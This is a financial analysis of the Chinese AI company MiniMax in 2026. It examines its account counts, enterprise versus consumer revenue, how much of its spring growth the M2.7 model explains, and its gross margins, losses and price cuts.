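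The count is also cumulative. MiniMax had 42,000 of these accounts at the end of 2024, gained 90,000 in the next nine months and reported exactly the sum, 132,000, at the end of September 2025. MiniMax removed no accounts from the total, so a student who tried the API once in 2024 is still counted. MiniMax's annual report says the company had "cumulatively served" 214,000 enterprise customers and developers by the end of 2025. KrASIA reported the same number as customers the company "now serves", which suggests that they were all still active.

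MiniMax doesn't seem to have defined the 2026 figures, but they fit the same running total. If the number of accounts grew evenly in the last quarter of 2025, there were about 185,000 in late November, and five times that is 925,000, close to the 1 million that Jiemian reported in late May as a fivefold increase. In August the company gave a figure of more than 2 million, ten times the number at the end of 2025, which also fits. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's revenue jumps 280% as business customers drive growth* (2026) calls these two million "enterprise developers", although they include individuals.

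MiniMax gained about 900 accounts a day in the last quarter of 2025, 5,300 a day between New Year and late May, and 11,000 a day over the summer. So nearly four-fifths of the million accounts Yun cited were less than five months old, and many probably belonged to people still trying out the models.

The total can also undercount people, because a company that builds M2.7 into a coding tool may send requests for thousands of programmers through one account.

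### How many accounts pay

MiniMax's draft listing document has the only detailed figures on payment. It counts an open-platform customer as paying if the account used at least $50 of API calls in the period.

| | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at the end of the period | 13,000 | 42,000 | 132,000 |
| Accounts active in an average month | 4,000 | 5,000 | 16,000 |
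| Paying accounts | 100 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Enterprise revenue per paying account | $27,020 | $12,454 | $6,167 |

In September 2025, the 2,500 paying accounts were 1.9% of the total. At the same proportion, a million users would include about 19,000 paying accounts. Revenue per paying account had fallen steeply, which MiniMax attributes to smaller customers joining the large early ones. The average was $6,167, but the typical paying customer spent less, because MiniMax divides all enterprise revenue, including custom projects and licences, by the number of paying accounts.

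The proportion may have risen since then. In its half-year results, MiniMax credits "paying individual users" with part of the growth in enterprise services, so a programmer's $10 Token Plan can count as enterprise revenue. Without a newer figure for paying accounts, 19,000 is only a rough guide.

### Was revenue half enterprise in May?

Yun told Bloomberg that revenue was now almost half enterprise and half consumer. Enterprise services brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, or 63.4% of the total, so the two lines can't have been equal throughout. Total revenue was about $41.4 million in the first quarter and $75.2 million in the second. If the enterprise shares in the two quarters were $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

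$$41.4\,s_1+75.2\,s_2=73.9$$

A lower share in the first quarter requires a higher one in the second. The table shows some possible pairs and the consumer revenue each would leave.

| Enterprise share, first quarter | Enterprise share, second quarter | Consumer revenue, first quarter | Consumer revenue, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76% | $24.8 million | $17.8 million |
| 50% | 71% | $20.7 million | $22.0 million |
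| 60% | 65% | $16.5 million | $26.1 million |
| 88% | 50% | $5.0 million | $37.6 million |

The last row shows what an even split in the second quarter would require, and it isn't believable. Subtracting the first nine months of 2025 from the full year leaves $15.1 million of consumer revenue and $10.5 million of enterprise revenue for the final quarter. Consumer revenue would have had to fall by two-thirds over the winter and then rise more than sevenfold in the spring.

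An even split in the first quarter fits much better. The enterprise share rose from 27% in the third quarter of 2025 to 41% in the fourth, so 50% would have continued the rise. Consumer revenue would also have followed a fairly smooth path. Yun may have been using figures from the first quarter, the last complete quarter before her interview.

She could also have counted individual Token Plan subscribers as consumers, which would make the enterprise share lower than in the accounts. To get from a second-quarter enterprise share of 71% to an even split, she would have had to move about $15.6 million of revenue to the consumer side. That would take some 520,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, or fewer on more expensive plans. It's possible, but that seems like a lot for a service with a million accounts, most of them new.

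Either way, Yun's remark probably understated how far the business had moved away from consumer apps. 第一财经 reported that enterprise services made up about 80% of ARR by August, up from about 30% a year earlier. iFeng's *B端暴涨7倍，MiniMax悄悄换了增长引擎* (2026) puts the August share at more than 80%.

### Which business grew

MiniMax's year-on-year comparisons combine growth in 2026 with growth from late 2025. Comparing two consecutive half-years better shows what changed around the time of M2.7. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and those for the second half of 2025 are the full year minus the first half.

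| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Latest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 | 57.2 |
| AI-native products | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 | 10.8 |
| Total | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 | 68.0 |

Enterprise services accounted for 84% of the increase. Their revenue more than quadrupled, while revenue from the consumer apps rose by about a third. Without that enterprise growth, MiniMax's total revenue would have risen by only 22%.

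The growth was therefore in the business line where M2.7 earns most of its money. But MiniMax doesn't report M2.7's revenue separately from that of the line's other services, such as API access to its video, speech and music models.

Consumer app revenue may have risen after the first half. If enterprise customers accounted for 80% of the $800 million, the apps' share would be $160 million a year, nearly twice their first-half rate. The increase would be smaller if the enterprise share was well above 80%. H3 may have contributed to the increase if it drew more people to Hailuo.

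### Revenue per account

If enterprise customers accounted for half of the $300 million, the million accounts would average $150 a year each. If their share was 71%, as it would have been after an even first quarter, the average would be $213. The table compares this with the averages at other dates, using four times each quarter's enterprise revenue and, for August, 80% of ARR.

| Period | Enterprise revenue, annual rate | Accounts | Revenue per account |
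|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $25 million | 132,000 | $188 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $42 million | 214,000 | $197 |
| Second quarter of 2026, at a 71% share | $213 million | 1 million | $213 |
| August 2026 | $640 million | 2 million | $320 |

Until the spring, revenue grew only slightly faster than the number of accounts, so MiniMax seems to have earned more mainly because more people signed up. Then average revenue per account rose by half in three months, even though about half of the accounts in August were less than three months old. Customers may have started using far more tokens per task, or August may have been an unusually good month.

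None of these averages describes a typical customer. A million accounts paying $150 each would bring in $150 million, and so would 1,000 companies paying $150,000 each while everyone else paid nothing. Revenue would be very stable in the first case because no single customer would matter, but losing a few dozen of the paying companies in the second could be a serious problem.

The cheapest Token Plan subscription costs $120 a year, so if all million accounts had one, MiniMax would earn $120 million a year. Even the lower estimate for May is above that, and it's very unlikely that every account was paying, so some customers must have spent much more than $120. If there were 19,000 paying accounts, the same proportion as in 2025, they would have spent an average of about $11,000 a year each at the 71% share. A small software company or a team of programmers running agents every day could spend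 that much.

### The large customers

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, is the only large API customer whose spending is public. It indirectly holds about 11% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's listing rules require MiniMax to disclose their dealings. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) shows that Alibaba paid $341,244 for API services in 2025 and $501,704 in the first half of 2026.

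At that rate, Alibaba spends about $1 million a year, as much as 6,700 accounts spend at the May average of $150. Its spending grew quickly, but its share of enterprise revenue fell from 1.3% in 2025 to 0.7% in the first half of 2026 because other customers' spending grew faster. If Alibaba Cloud's sales of M2.7 to its own customers fall under this agreement, they earned MiniMax at most $500,000 in those six months.

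MiniMax expects Alibaba to spend much more. In August, the two companies raised the limit on these purchases for 2026 from $0.65 million to $7.5 million, and set limits of $22 million for 2027 and $33 million for 2028. To reach the 2026 limit, Alibaba would have to spend 14 times as much in the second half as in the first, and MiniMax warns that actual use may differ from the limits. This later spending could not have contributed to the doubling in May.

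The draft listing document also says that MiniMax's five largest customers provided 44.1% of its revenue in 2024 and 21.7% in the first nine months of 2025. The largest customer paid $9.4 million in 2024, more than the $8.7 million that enterprise services earned in total. At least part of that money must have come from the consumer side of the business, most likely from advertising, which MiniMax sells in its apps through an intermediary. The 2024 share therefore doesn't measure how much MiniMax depended on a few API users.

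That intermediary was probably also the largest customer in 2025, at $7.8 million. The other four in the top five paid about $3.8 million together. If all four were buying enterprise services, then four out of 132,000 accounts supplied a quarter of that line's revenue. MiniMax's half-year results don't update these figures, so a few new customers could have supplied a large part of the growth in 2026 without the results showing it.

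Customers' unpaid bills rose during the half-year, which is weak evidence that businesses mattered, because individuals usually pay for subscriptions in advance. App stores and advertising platforms can also owe MiniMax money, but consumer revenue grew too little to explain most of the rise.

### China and abroad

MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, but its business in China grew much faster. The figures are again in millions of dollars.

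| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 12.8 | 45.7 | 32.9 |
| Rest of the world | 35.8 | 70.8 | 35.0 |

Revenue from mainland China more than tripled, and its share of the total rose from 26% to 39%. Revenue from the rest of the world almost doubled. Customers in mainland China accounted for nearly half of the growth, so foreign programmers switching to a cheap Chinese model can't explain all of it.

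MiniMax doesn't break down each business line by region, but its totals are enough to estimate the minimum enterprise growth in each. Consumer revenue rose by only $10.8 million worldwide. Even if all of that increase came from mainland China, enterprise revenue there must have grown by at least $22 million. Likewise, enterprise revenue abroad must have grown by at least $24 million. Both figures assume that consumer revenue didn't fall in either region. Enterprise growth was therefore split fairly evenly, with mainland China and the rest of the world each contributing at least 38%.

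The regional figures depend on the payer's location, which isn't always where people use the models. According to the draft listing document, MiniMax assigns app revenue by the user's billing address and open-platform revenue by the customer's country of incorporation. A Chinese company that buys tokens through a subsidiary in Singapore would count as foreign. An individual programmer isn't incorporated anywhere, so MiniMax must use other information, perhaps billing details.

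Singapore supplied $13.0 million, or 24%, of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $10.9 million from the United States. Singapore's roughly six million people are unlikely to have used the products that much. Advertising brought in $11.2 million over the same months, and if the intermediary that sells it is based in Singapore, most of the Singapore revenue is weak evidence of where MiniMax's users live.

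## How much of the growth M2.7 explains

M2.7 probably caused part of the growth in spring 2026, but we have no good evidence that it caused most of the growth. Demand for MiniMax's models was already climbing steeply before the release, and revenue grew even faster after M3 came out. MiniMax's revenue also kept rising after early April, when M2.7's traffic began to fall in the best public data on weekly use. Those data cover only a small part of the company's sales.

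### The case for M2.7

The timing is consistent with M2.7 contributing to the growth, because it was MiniMax's newest language model throughout the two months in which ARR doubled. Most of the new revenue came from enterprise services, and M2.7 was much better than M2.5 at office work, so some customers had a new reason to pay.

MiniMax had also trained M2.7 for agents like OpenClaw, which were spreading quickly. OpenClaw is open source and takes instructions through people's messaging apps. It can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send emails. MiniMax noticed that many OpenClaw users wanted an assistant that had a consistent personality as well as one that got work done, and trained M2.7 for both. It reports that M2.7 followed its instructions 97% of the time when working with 40 "skills", each a set of directions more than 2,000 tokens long. That could matter more to someone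 running an agent all day than a point or two on a coding test, though MiniMax gives no comparable figure for M2.5.

MiniMax's management credited better models with the rise in ARR up to August, and Yan expects the next models, M3.1 and M3 Pro, to increase it further, as Now Finance's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動* reports. The company's annual report had already credited better models, M2.5 above all, with February's jump in use. But MiniMax released five language models between October 2025 and June 2026, so almost any period of strong growth would have come soon after a release, whether or not the release caused it.

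### Growth that began before March

In February, daily token use of the M2 models was already more than six times December's level. Use through the Coding Plan had grown more than tenfold, according to MiniMax. M2.5 also quickly topped the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) shows M2.5 processing 2.83 trillion tokens in a week in late February, more than twice as many as any other model.

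A sixfold rise in two months means use multiplied by about 2.4 each month, on average. MiniMax's total token use in July was 20 times January's, which means it multiplied by about 1.65 each month. The first figure covers only the M2 text models and starts from a small base, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, they don't show use growing faster after M2.7 came out.

The whole market was growing too. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that traffic on OpenRouter rose 11.1-fold in the year to mid-April, an average of 22% a month. At that rate traffic grows by about 82% in three months, and MiniMax's revenue happened to rise by 82% between the first and second quarters. A company could have grown as fast as MiniMax just by keeping its share of such a market at steady prices. But OpenRouter probably grew faster than the market as a whole, because it was winning new users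 itself.

Codesota also argues that developers were choosing models more by price than by quality, since most of the companies gaining share were Chinese ones with cheap models. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* likewise attributes MiniMax's growth to demand for cheaper alternatives to American models. A low price helped M2.7, but it can't explain why customers would choose M2.7 over M2.5, which cost the same or less.

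### Why agents use so many tokens

If someone asks a chatbot a 200-token question and gets a 500-token answer, the exchange uses 700 tokens. An agent's first request is much longer, because it includes the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and notes about the user. If the first request has *s* tokens, each step adds *g* more, and the task takes *n* requests, the total input is

$$ns+\frac{g\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

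If the agent's first request contains 10,000 tokens and each later one is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, 20 requests send 390,000 tokens. If the agent also writes 200 tokens per request, the task uses 394,000 tokens, about 560 times as many as the chat. A task with 40 requests needs about three times as much input as one with 20, because the later requests are the longest.

With all the repeated text cached, the customer pays full price for only 29,000 of the 390,000 input tokens. The agent's task then costs about 3.5 cents on M2.7, compared with 0.07 cents for the chat. The agent uses 560 times as many tokens but brings in only about 50 times as much revenue, so a shift from chat to agents makes token use grow much faster than revenue.

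M2.7's traffic looks like agent work. On one day recorded on its OpenRouter page, the model processed 4.58 billion input tokens and generated 60.2 million output tokens, a ratio of about 76 to 1.

Doubling MiniMax's revenue wouldn't take many agents. According to the annual report, running M2.5 continuously costs $1 an hour at 100 tokens a second, and $10,000 would run four agents for a year. The second figure works out at 29 cents an hour per agent and presumably assumes a lower speed. An extra $150 million a year would take about 17,000 agents running non-stop at the higher rate, or 60,000 at the lower one.

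OpenClaw was the largest listed app on OpenRouter that spring. Its token count rose from 291 billion in late February to 894 billion at the start of April, according to OpenRouter. By 28 April the count had fallen to 307 billion, while that of a rival, Hermes Agent, had grown from 41 billion to 192 billion. Demand for agents continued after the rush to OpenClaw faded, and some OpenClaw users may have moved to subscriptions, which would take their traffic off OpenRouter.

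MiniMax offered its own cloud-hosted version of OpenClaw, called MaxClaw. KrASIA reported in March that it was already popular and came with a basic MiniMax Agent subscription at no extra charge for API use. MaxClaw is a consumer product, and consumer revenue grew too little for it to have directly supplied much of the overall growth.

OpenClaw and M2.7 both help explain the growth. OpenClaw created demand for tokens, and MiniMax needed a cheap model that could handle long tasks to capture some of it. But M2.5 was already attracting some of that demand in February, so M2.7 explains only the growth from the additional customers and use it brought in.

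### Subscriptions and larger bills

Subscribers to the Coding Plan and Token Plan pay a fixed monthly fee, so they can leave an agent running without risking a large bill. A better model raises MiniMax's subscription income only if it leads more people to subscribe, move to a larger plan or keep their subscription.

The accounts put a rough limit on how much these plans contributed. Revenue booked over a period, which should include subscriptions, rose from about $12 million in the first half of 2025 to $34 million in the first half of 2026. That $22 million rise is about a quarter of the total increase of $86 million, and part of it must have come from consumer apps. Unless MiniMax books its plans in an unusual way, most of the growth came from customers who paid according to how much they used.

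Some of those customers may have paid more for the same work, since fixing a bug in SWE-rebench's test cost nearly twice as much on M2.7 as on M2.5. Enterprise services probably made up about half of February's $150 million ARR. If all of that half came from language models, and every customer switched to M2.7 for work like the test, existing customers' bills would have risen by about $63 million a year, or two-fifths of the growth to $300 million.

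This is an upper limit, because only about half of MiniMax's traffic on OpenRouter had moved to M2.7 by mid-April, which would cut the effect to about a fifth of the growth. The extra revenue would still be due to M2.7, but it wouldn't come from the influx of users that Bloomberg described.

### Video and speech

MiniMax also sells video and speech models through its API. OpenRouter's page for MiniMax M2.7 lists Hailuo 2.3, a video model, at $0.0817 a second, so a six-second clip costs $0.49, about as much as two of the bug fixes priced earlier. Selling about 25 million such clips a month would have doubled February's ARR. That volume is conceivable. According to KrASIA, MiniMax's video models had produced more than 600 million videos by the end of 2025, though many of them must have come from the consumer app.

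However, video revenue was less likely to surge that spring, because Hailuo 2.3 had been out since October 2025 and its successor, H3, didn't arrive until about the start of August. MiniMax also didn't single out video when it explained the half-year's enterprise growth. Video and speech probably added to the growth, but they are unlikely to have caused a sudden doubling.

### M2.7 on OpenRouter, week by week

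The table uses OpenRouter's weekly counts, in trillions of tokens, to compare use of M2.5 and M2.7 around the release. The second row comes from the weekly changes OpenRouter showed on 27 March. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, published the counts for one week in April, and Caixin gave a figure for M2.7 on 1 June.

| Week | M2.7 | M2.5 | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To about 21 February | – | 2.83 | 2.83 | OpenRouter |
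| To about 19 March | 0.05 | 1.48 | 1.53 | Calculated |
| To about 26 March | 1.08 | 1.05 | 2.13 | OpenRouter |
| To about 31 March | 1.32 | 0.77 | 2.09 | OpenRouter |
| 13–19 April | 0.96 | 1.05 | 2.01 | Coinlive |
| To about 27 April | 0.78 | 0.66 or less | 1.43 or less | OpenRouter |
| Late May | 0.53 | Not given | – | Caixin |

M2.5 had lost nearly half its February traffic by the time M2.7 came out. In M2.7's first full week, the two models' combined traffic rose by 39%. M2.7 gained about 1.03 trillion tokens that week and M2.5 lost 0.43 trillion, so even if all of M2.5's loss went to M2.7, more than half of M2.7's gain was additional traffic for MiniMax. This is the best evidence that M2.7 attracted new customers, or at least brought some back.

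The effect didn't last. Combined traffic stayed at about 2 trillion tokens until mid-April, then dropped, and it never returned to February's level. M2.5 overtook M2.7 again for a while. MiniMax released M2.7's weights on 11 April, and the model's traffic fell by 19% in the following week. These counts exclude people who ran their own copies but include customers of other companies hosting M2.7 on OpenRouter, so the release doesn't seem to have brought a rush of new use there.

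By late May, M2.7's traffic on OpenRouter was 60% below its level at the start of April. If MiniMax's direct customers had behaved the same way, M2.7 could explain a jump in revenue in late March but not a doubling over the next two months. They may well have behaved differently, because OpenRouter's users can easily switch models, while a company that has built M2.7 into its software has more reason to stay. OpenRouter also warns that its rankings leave out use through a model developer's own API and don't measure spending.

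### What that traffic was worth

An ARR of $300 million is about $5.8 million a week. M2.7's 526 billion tokens in late May were worth a small fraction of that, whichever price one uses.

| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Value of the week's tokens | Share of $5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codesota's average for MiniMax | $0.48 | $252,000 | 4.4% |
| List price for fresh input | $0.30 | $158,000 | 2.7% |
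| 90% of input cached, 1.3% of tokens output | $0.10 | $52,000 | 0.9% |

The last estimate is probably the closest for agent work. Codesota's average looks too high, because it would require a fifth of the tokens to be output at M2.7's list prices, even with no caching. At 10 cents per million, the extra $2.9 million a week that MiniMax needed to double its ARR would take 29 trillion tokens, more than OpenRouter's entire mid-April traffic of 20.6 trillion. Nearly all of the growth must therefore have happened elsewhere, probably among customers who bought from MiniMax directly.

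MiniMax didn't receive all the money spent on these tokens either. OpenRouter currently lists four other companies that host M2.7. One of them, Groq, runs the model at 217 tokens a second and charges twice MiniMax's standard input price. Some use also brings in no revenue. According to OpenRouter, a free version of M3 processed 3.43 trillion tokens in the week to 9 September, more than six times M2.7's total for that week in late May.

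### How fast MiniMax would have grown anyway

To estimate M2.7's effect, we need to know how much MiniMax would have grown if it had sold only M2.5 and its other products. The table starts from an ARR of $150 million at the end of February, and we assume that ARR reached $300 million three months later.

| Monthly growth without M2.7 | ARR in late May without M2.7 | Growth left to explain | Share of the $150 million increase |
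|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $100 million | 67% |
| 15% | $228 million | $72 million | 48% |
| 20% | $259 million | $41 million | 27% |
| 26% | $300 million | None | 0% |

The winter's growth of about 10% a month is probably too low a baseline for the spring, because it mostly covers months before M2.5 and the OpenClaw boom. The 22% average growth of OpenRouter's traffic may be too high, since M2.5 was already losing ground there and would have lost more as rivals released new models. A rate of roughly 15% to 20% seems reasonable, which would leave between a quarter and a half of the increase for M2.7 and anything else new that spring. This is a guess, and a small change in the assumed rate would change that share a lot.

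ARR grew by about 39% a month between late May and late August, compared with 26% a month over the three months before. M3 was MiniMax's newest language model for nearly all of the later period, so the spring growth under M2.7 was not unusual for the company. Caijing reports that M3 cost the same as the M2 models, and that MiniMax credited it with attracting new customers and giving existing ones more uses for its models. This supports the view that better models, including M2.7, increase sales. But the same growth could have come from rising demand for agents, with customers choosing whichever MiniMax model was newest. OpenClaw, for instance, offered M3 as one of its default models by August, according to iFeng.

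M3's effect on revenue is no easier to isolate than M2.7's, because H3 came out the same summer. People downloaded H3 more than 24 million times in just over three weeks and published more than 300 models derived from it. The downloads brought in no API revenue, but Caijing reports that M3 and H3 were driving ARR together.

MiniMax's later models did better on OpenRouter than M2.7 had in May. In July a MiniMax model ranked third there, according to *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026). According to OpenRouter, by mid-November M3.1 Flash was processing 535 billion tokens in a single day, slightly more than M2.7 had processed in that whole week in May. OpenRouter had grown so much by then that this placed M3.1 Flash only eighth.

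### What MiniMax would have to disclose

Monthly revenue for each model from January to June would help show how much of the growth M2.7 explains, but it wouldn't be enough, because some of M2.7's revenue may have come from customers who switched from M2.5. For example, if M2.7 was earning $100 million a year by May while M2.5's annual revenue had fallen by $60 million, M2.7 may have added only about $40 million.

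MiniMax could also divide May's revenue between accounts opened before and after 18 March, and report which model each new account used first. For older accounts, it could report both usage and the average price paid. This would help separate revenue from new customers, existing customers doing more work, and existing customers paying more for the same work.

Even these figures could overstate M2.7's effect, because customers who came for OpenClaw or a low price would probably have picked the newest model anyway. Daily API revenue for the weeks around the release would help isolate that effect. M2.7 became available on a single day, while demand for agents grew over months, so a sharp rise within days of 18 March would be hard to attribute to anything else.

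MiniMax has all of these figures because it records every request for billing. If it publishes any of them, it will most likely do so in a prospectus for the Shanghai listing.

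## Whether the growth brings profit

By the end of June 2026, MiniMax's growth had brought in very little extra gross profit, and its loss had grown much larger. M2.7 may well have earned more on each sale than the company's other services, as Yun told Bloomberg. But MiniMax as a whole kept less than 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct cost of its services, and it spent more than $2.50 on research for every dollar of revenue. Lower serving costs could raise that margin a good deal, but MiniMax would still need several times its spring revenue to cover its research.

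### Yun's 25% and the 17.9% in the accounts

The 25% gross margin Yun quoted in late May 2026 was for the whole of 2025. MiniMax reported a gross profit of $20.1 million that year, a margin of 25.4%, up from 12.2% in 2024. The margin for the first half of 2026 turned out to be 17.9%.

In its half-year results, MiniMax compares that 17.9% with 12.1% in the first half of 2025. Progress between those periods was not steady, as the middle column below shows. That column covers the second half of 2025 and is the full year minus the first half. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

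| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |
| Direct cost of services | 26.7 | 32.2 | 95.8 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.5 | 296.9 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 293.0 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $4.56 | $2.31 | $2.51 |

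The margin nearly tripled in late 2025 and then fell by almost half. Between the last two half-years, revenue rose by $68.0 million and the direct cost of services rose by $63.5 million, so MiniMax kept about 6.5 cents of each extra dollar of revenue during the months when ARR doubled.

In its results announcement, MiniMax attributed the margin's rise from 12.1% to 17.9% to "improving infrastructure efficiency" but didn't explain the fall from 33.7%. The company had given much the same reason for the improvement in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). If efficiency kept improving, something else must have pushed the margin down, such as lower prices, heavy use by customers on fixed fees, or servers rented ahead of demand.

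Yun's claim about M2.7 could still be true. If the consumer apps made no gross profit, all $20.8 million came from enterprise services, at a margin of 28%. If the apps earned 25%, the margin on enterprise services was only about 14%. In either case, M2.7 could have had a margin above 25%, as long as other services did worse. For example, if M2.7 brought in a third of the company's revenue at a margin of 30%, everything else averaged about 12%. MiniMax hasn't published M2.7's margin or said which costs it includes, and a figure for one model may leave out the cost of idle servers and free use.

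Huxiu's *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site, blames the fall mainly on cheap Token Plan subscriptions and the price war. For example, the bug fix priced earlier costs about $0.23 on M2.7, so a subscriber who runs ten a day on a $10 plan uses about $68 worth of tokens a month at list prices. If MiniMax's margin at those prices is 30%, serving that subscriber costs it $48. Subscriptions supplied only a modest part of the revenue growth, but a fairly small number of heavy users could have added a lot to costs.

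### From $116.6 million in revenue to a $293.0 million loss

The table follows the half-year accounts from revenue down to the loss, again in millions of dollars.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Direct cost of services | −26.7 | −95.8 |
| **Gross profit** | **3.7** | **20.8** |
| Other income | 20.3 | 8.0 |
| Selling and distribution | −32.8 | −27.0 |
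| Administration | −14.8 | −30.2 |
| Research and development | −124.3 | −296.9 |
| Revaluation of investors' preferred shares | −253.9 | −31.0 |
| Finance costs and bad debts | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| **Reported net loss** | **−402.2** | **−358.0** |
| Add back: revaluation, staff shares and listing costs | 263.5 | 65.0 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **−138.7** | **−293.0** |

The reported loss narrowed by 11% while the adjusted loss more than doubled, and the difference comes from the revaluation line. Before the listing, MiniMax's investors held preferred shares that they could ask the company to buy back. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt, so when MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew and the company had to book a loss, though it paid no cash. These losses stopped when the preferred shares turned into ordinary ones on 9 January. Without the revaluations, the loss would have risen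 from $148.3 million to $327.0 million.

The adjusted loss is therefore the better guide to how the business is doing, though it leaves out $28.2 million in shares given to staff, which are a cost to the other shareholders. Neither figure includes anything for copyright claims, because MiniMax says it can't predict the outcome of its cases and has set no money aside for them. TMTPost puts the worst case in a lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner over Hailuo at $75 million.

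Research and development is by far MiniMax's largest cost, and the company attributes the increase in that spending mainly to renting computing power for training. Even with no research spending, MiniMax would have lost about $28 million before revaluations and finance costs, because its gross profit was smaller than its selling and administrative costs.

### The case that margins will rise

MiniMax's supporters can point out that in the first half the company had to serve a sudden rush of agent traffic on software it was still improving. By late August, MiniMax said that its text models' throughput per unit of computing power had tripled in a little over two months, as 虎嗅网's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) reports. If the same chips produce three times as many tokens, the computing cost of each token falls by two-thirds. Most of that gain came too late to affect the first-half accounts.

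Yan also told analysts that M3.1 was meant to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, according to 第一财经. MiniMax would then lower its prices to attract more use, and he expected the gross margin to keep improving.

At a margin of 17.9%, serving costs take 82.1 cents of each dollar of revenue. If those costs fell by two-thirds across the whole business, the same service would cost 27.4 cents. MiniMax could then halve its prices, still have a margin of 45%, and earn slightly more gross profit than before, even if customers used no more tokens. This calculation overstates the likely gain, because M3.1 wouldn't make video or older models cheaper to run, and M3 at launch may have cost more per token than the average for the half-year.

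Management's forecast was much more cautious. TMTPost reports that management promised a better margin in the second half of 2026 than in the first, but not a return to the roughly 34% of late 2025. MiniMax either expected the savings to arrive slowly or planned to pass most of them on to customers. M3.1 Flash was in wide use by November, but MiniMax doesn't seem to have said whether M3.1 met its cost target.

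Growth can also help by spreading fixed costs over more revenue. Selling costs fell by 18% from a year earlier while revenue nearly quadrupled, so MiniMax wasn't buying its growth with advertising. *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026), a more favorable article from TMTPost's Chinese service, 钛媒体, notes that the adjusted loss fell from 456% of revenue to 251% over the year. At August's ARR of $800 million, even a 17.9% margin would bring in about $71 million of gross profit in six months, more than the first half's $57 million in selling and administrative costs.

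That ARR figure needs some caution because MiniMax seems to annualize one week's revenue. Huxiu reports that management confirmed this on the August call.

### The case that spending is running ahead

Critics can fairly point out that the fall in the adjusted loss from 456% to 251% of revenue all happened in 2025. The loss was already down to 231% of revenue in the second half of that year, then rose to 251% in the half-year that included M2.7.

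Yun told Bloomberg that revenue had grown by 160% in 2025 and research spending by only 33%. Both figures were correct, but from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, research spending grew almost as fast as revenue (131% against 140%). Because revenue started from a much lower base, the amount by which research spending exceeded it grew by about $100 million.

At the first half's pace, research, selling and administration cost MiniMax $708 million a year. The table shows how much gross profit would be available to cover these expenses at different levels of revenue and gross margin.

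| Annual revenue | Gross profit at 17.9% | At 33.7% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $54 million | $101 million | $150 million |
| $800 million | $143 million | $270 million | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $179 million | $337 million | $500 million |

None of these comes close to break-even. For that, MiniMax would need about $4 billion of revenue at its first-half margin, $2.1 billion at its late-2025 margin, or $1.4 billion at a 50% margin. The last figure is conceivable for a company that says its ARR grew from $150 million to $800 million in six months, but it would be enough only if costs didn't rise in the meantime.

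MiniMax plans to spend far more. According to its shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), it has set aside $1.62 billion of newly raised money to spend on computing infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. The company calculates that this will add $92.6 million a month to a research budget that averaged $49.5 million a month in the first half.

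Much of the money will go to Alibaba, which owns part of MiniMax and rents it computing power. MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud $75.6 million in the first half of 2026, about 150 times what Alibaba paid for MiniMax's models. In August the two companies agreed, subject to a shareholder vote, to raise the limit on these purchases from $115 million to $300 million for 2026, and to $400 million for 2027 and $500 million for 2028. MiniMax doesn't have to spend up to these limits, but it based them on what it expects to spend.

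MiniMax could spend less by no longer training new models, but it would then probably lose much of its revenue within a year. Rivals overtook M2.7 within ten weeks, and customers who pay by the token can leave at any time.

TMTPost cites a Citi forecast of an adjusted loss of about $710 million in 2026, which implies a loss of $417 million in the second half. If second-half revenue were roughly $358 million, as August's ARR implies, MiniMax would lose about $1.16 for each dollar of revenue, less than half the earlier rate. Both sides could then claim to be right, because the loss would be growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue.

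### Price cuts

Bloomberg's host raised the price war with Yun, noting that DeepSeek was about to make a steep discount on its flagship model, V4 Pro, permanent. Yun answered that MiniMax's technical improvements let it offer similar models at a lower price, sometimes with a higher margin. That can work only while costs fall faster than prices. At a 17.9% margin, a 10% price cut with unchanged costs would reduce the margin to about 9%, and an 18% cut would eliminate it.

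A few days later, on 1 June, MiniMax launched M3 at twice M2.7's API prices, and about a week afterwards it announced a permanent 50% cut that brought M3's prices down to M2.7's, according to TMTPost. The bank JPMorgan downgraded the shares and concluded that the market had rejected the increase. If MiniMax had planned on a 50% margin at the launch price, the cut would have left it with no margin. But M3 was on sale for only one month of the half-year, so it can't explain most of the fall in the margin.

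The company tried again with M4. Released on 3 December, it costs $0.80 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.05 for cached input and $3.10 for output, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). At those prices the bug fix costs about $0.41, nearly 80% more than on M2.7. But M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token, almost seven times as many as M2.7, so the company may well earn less on each sale.

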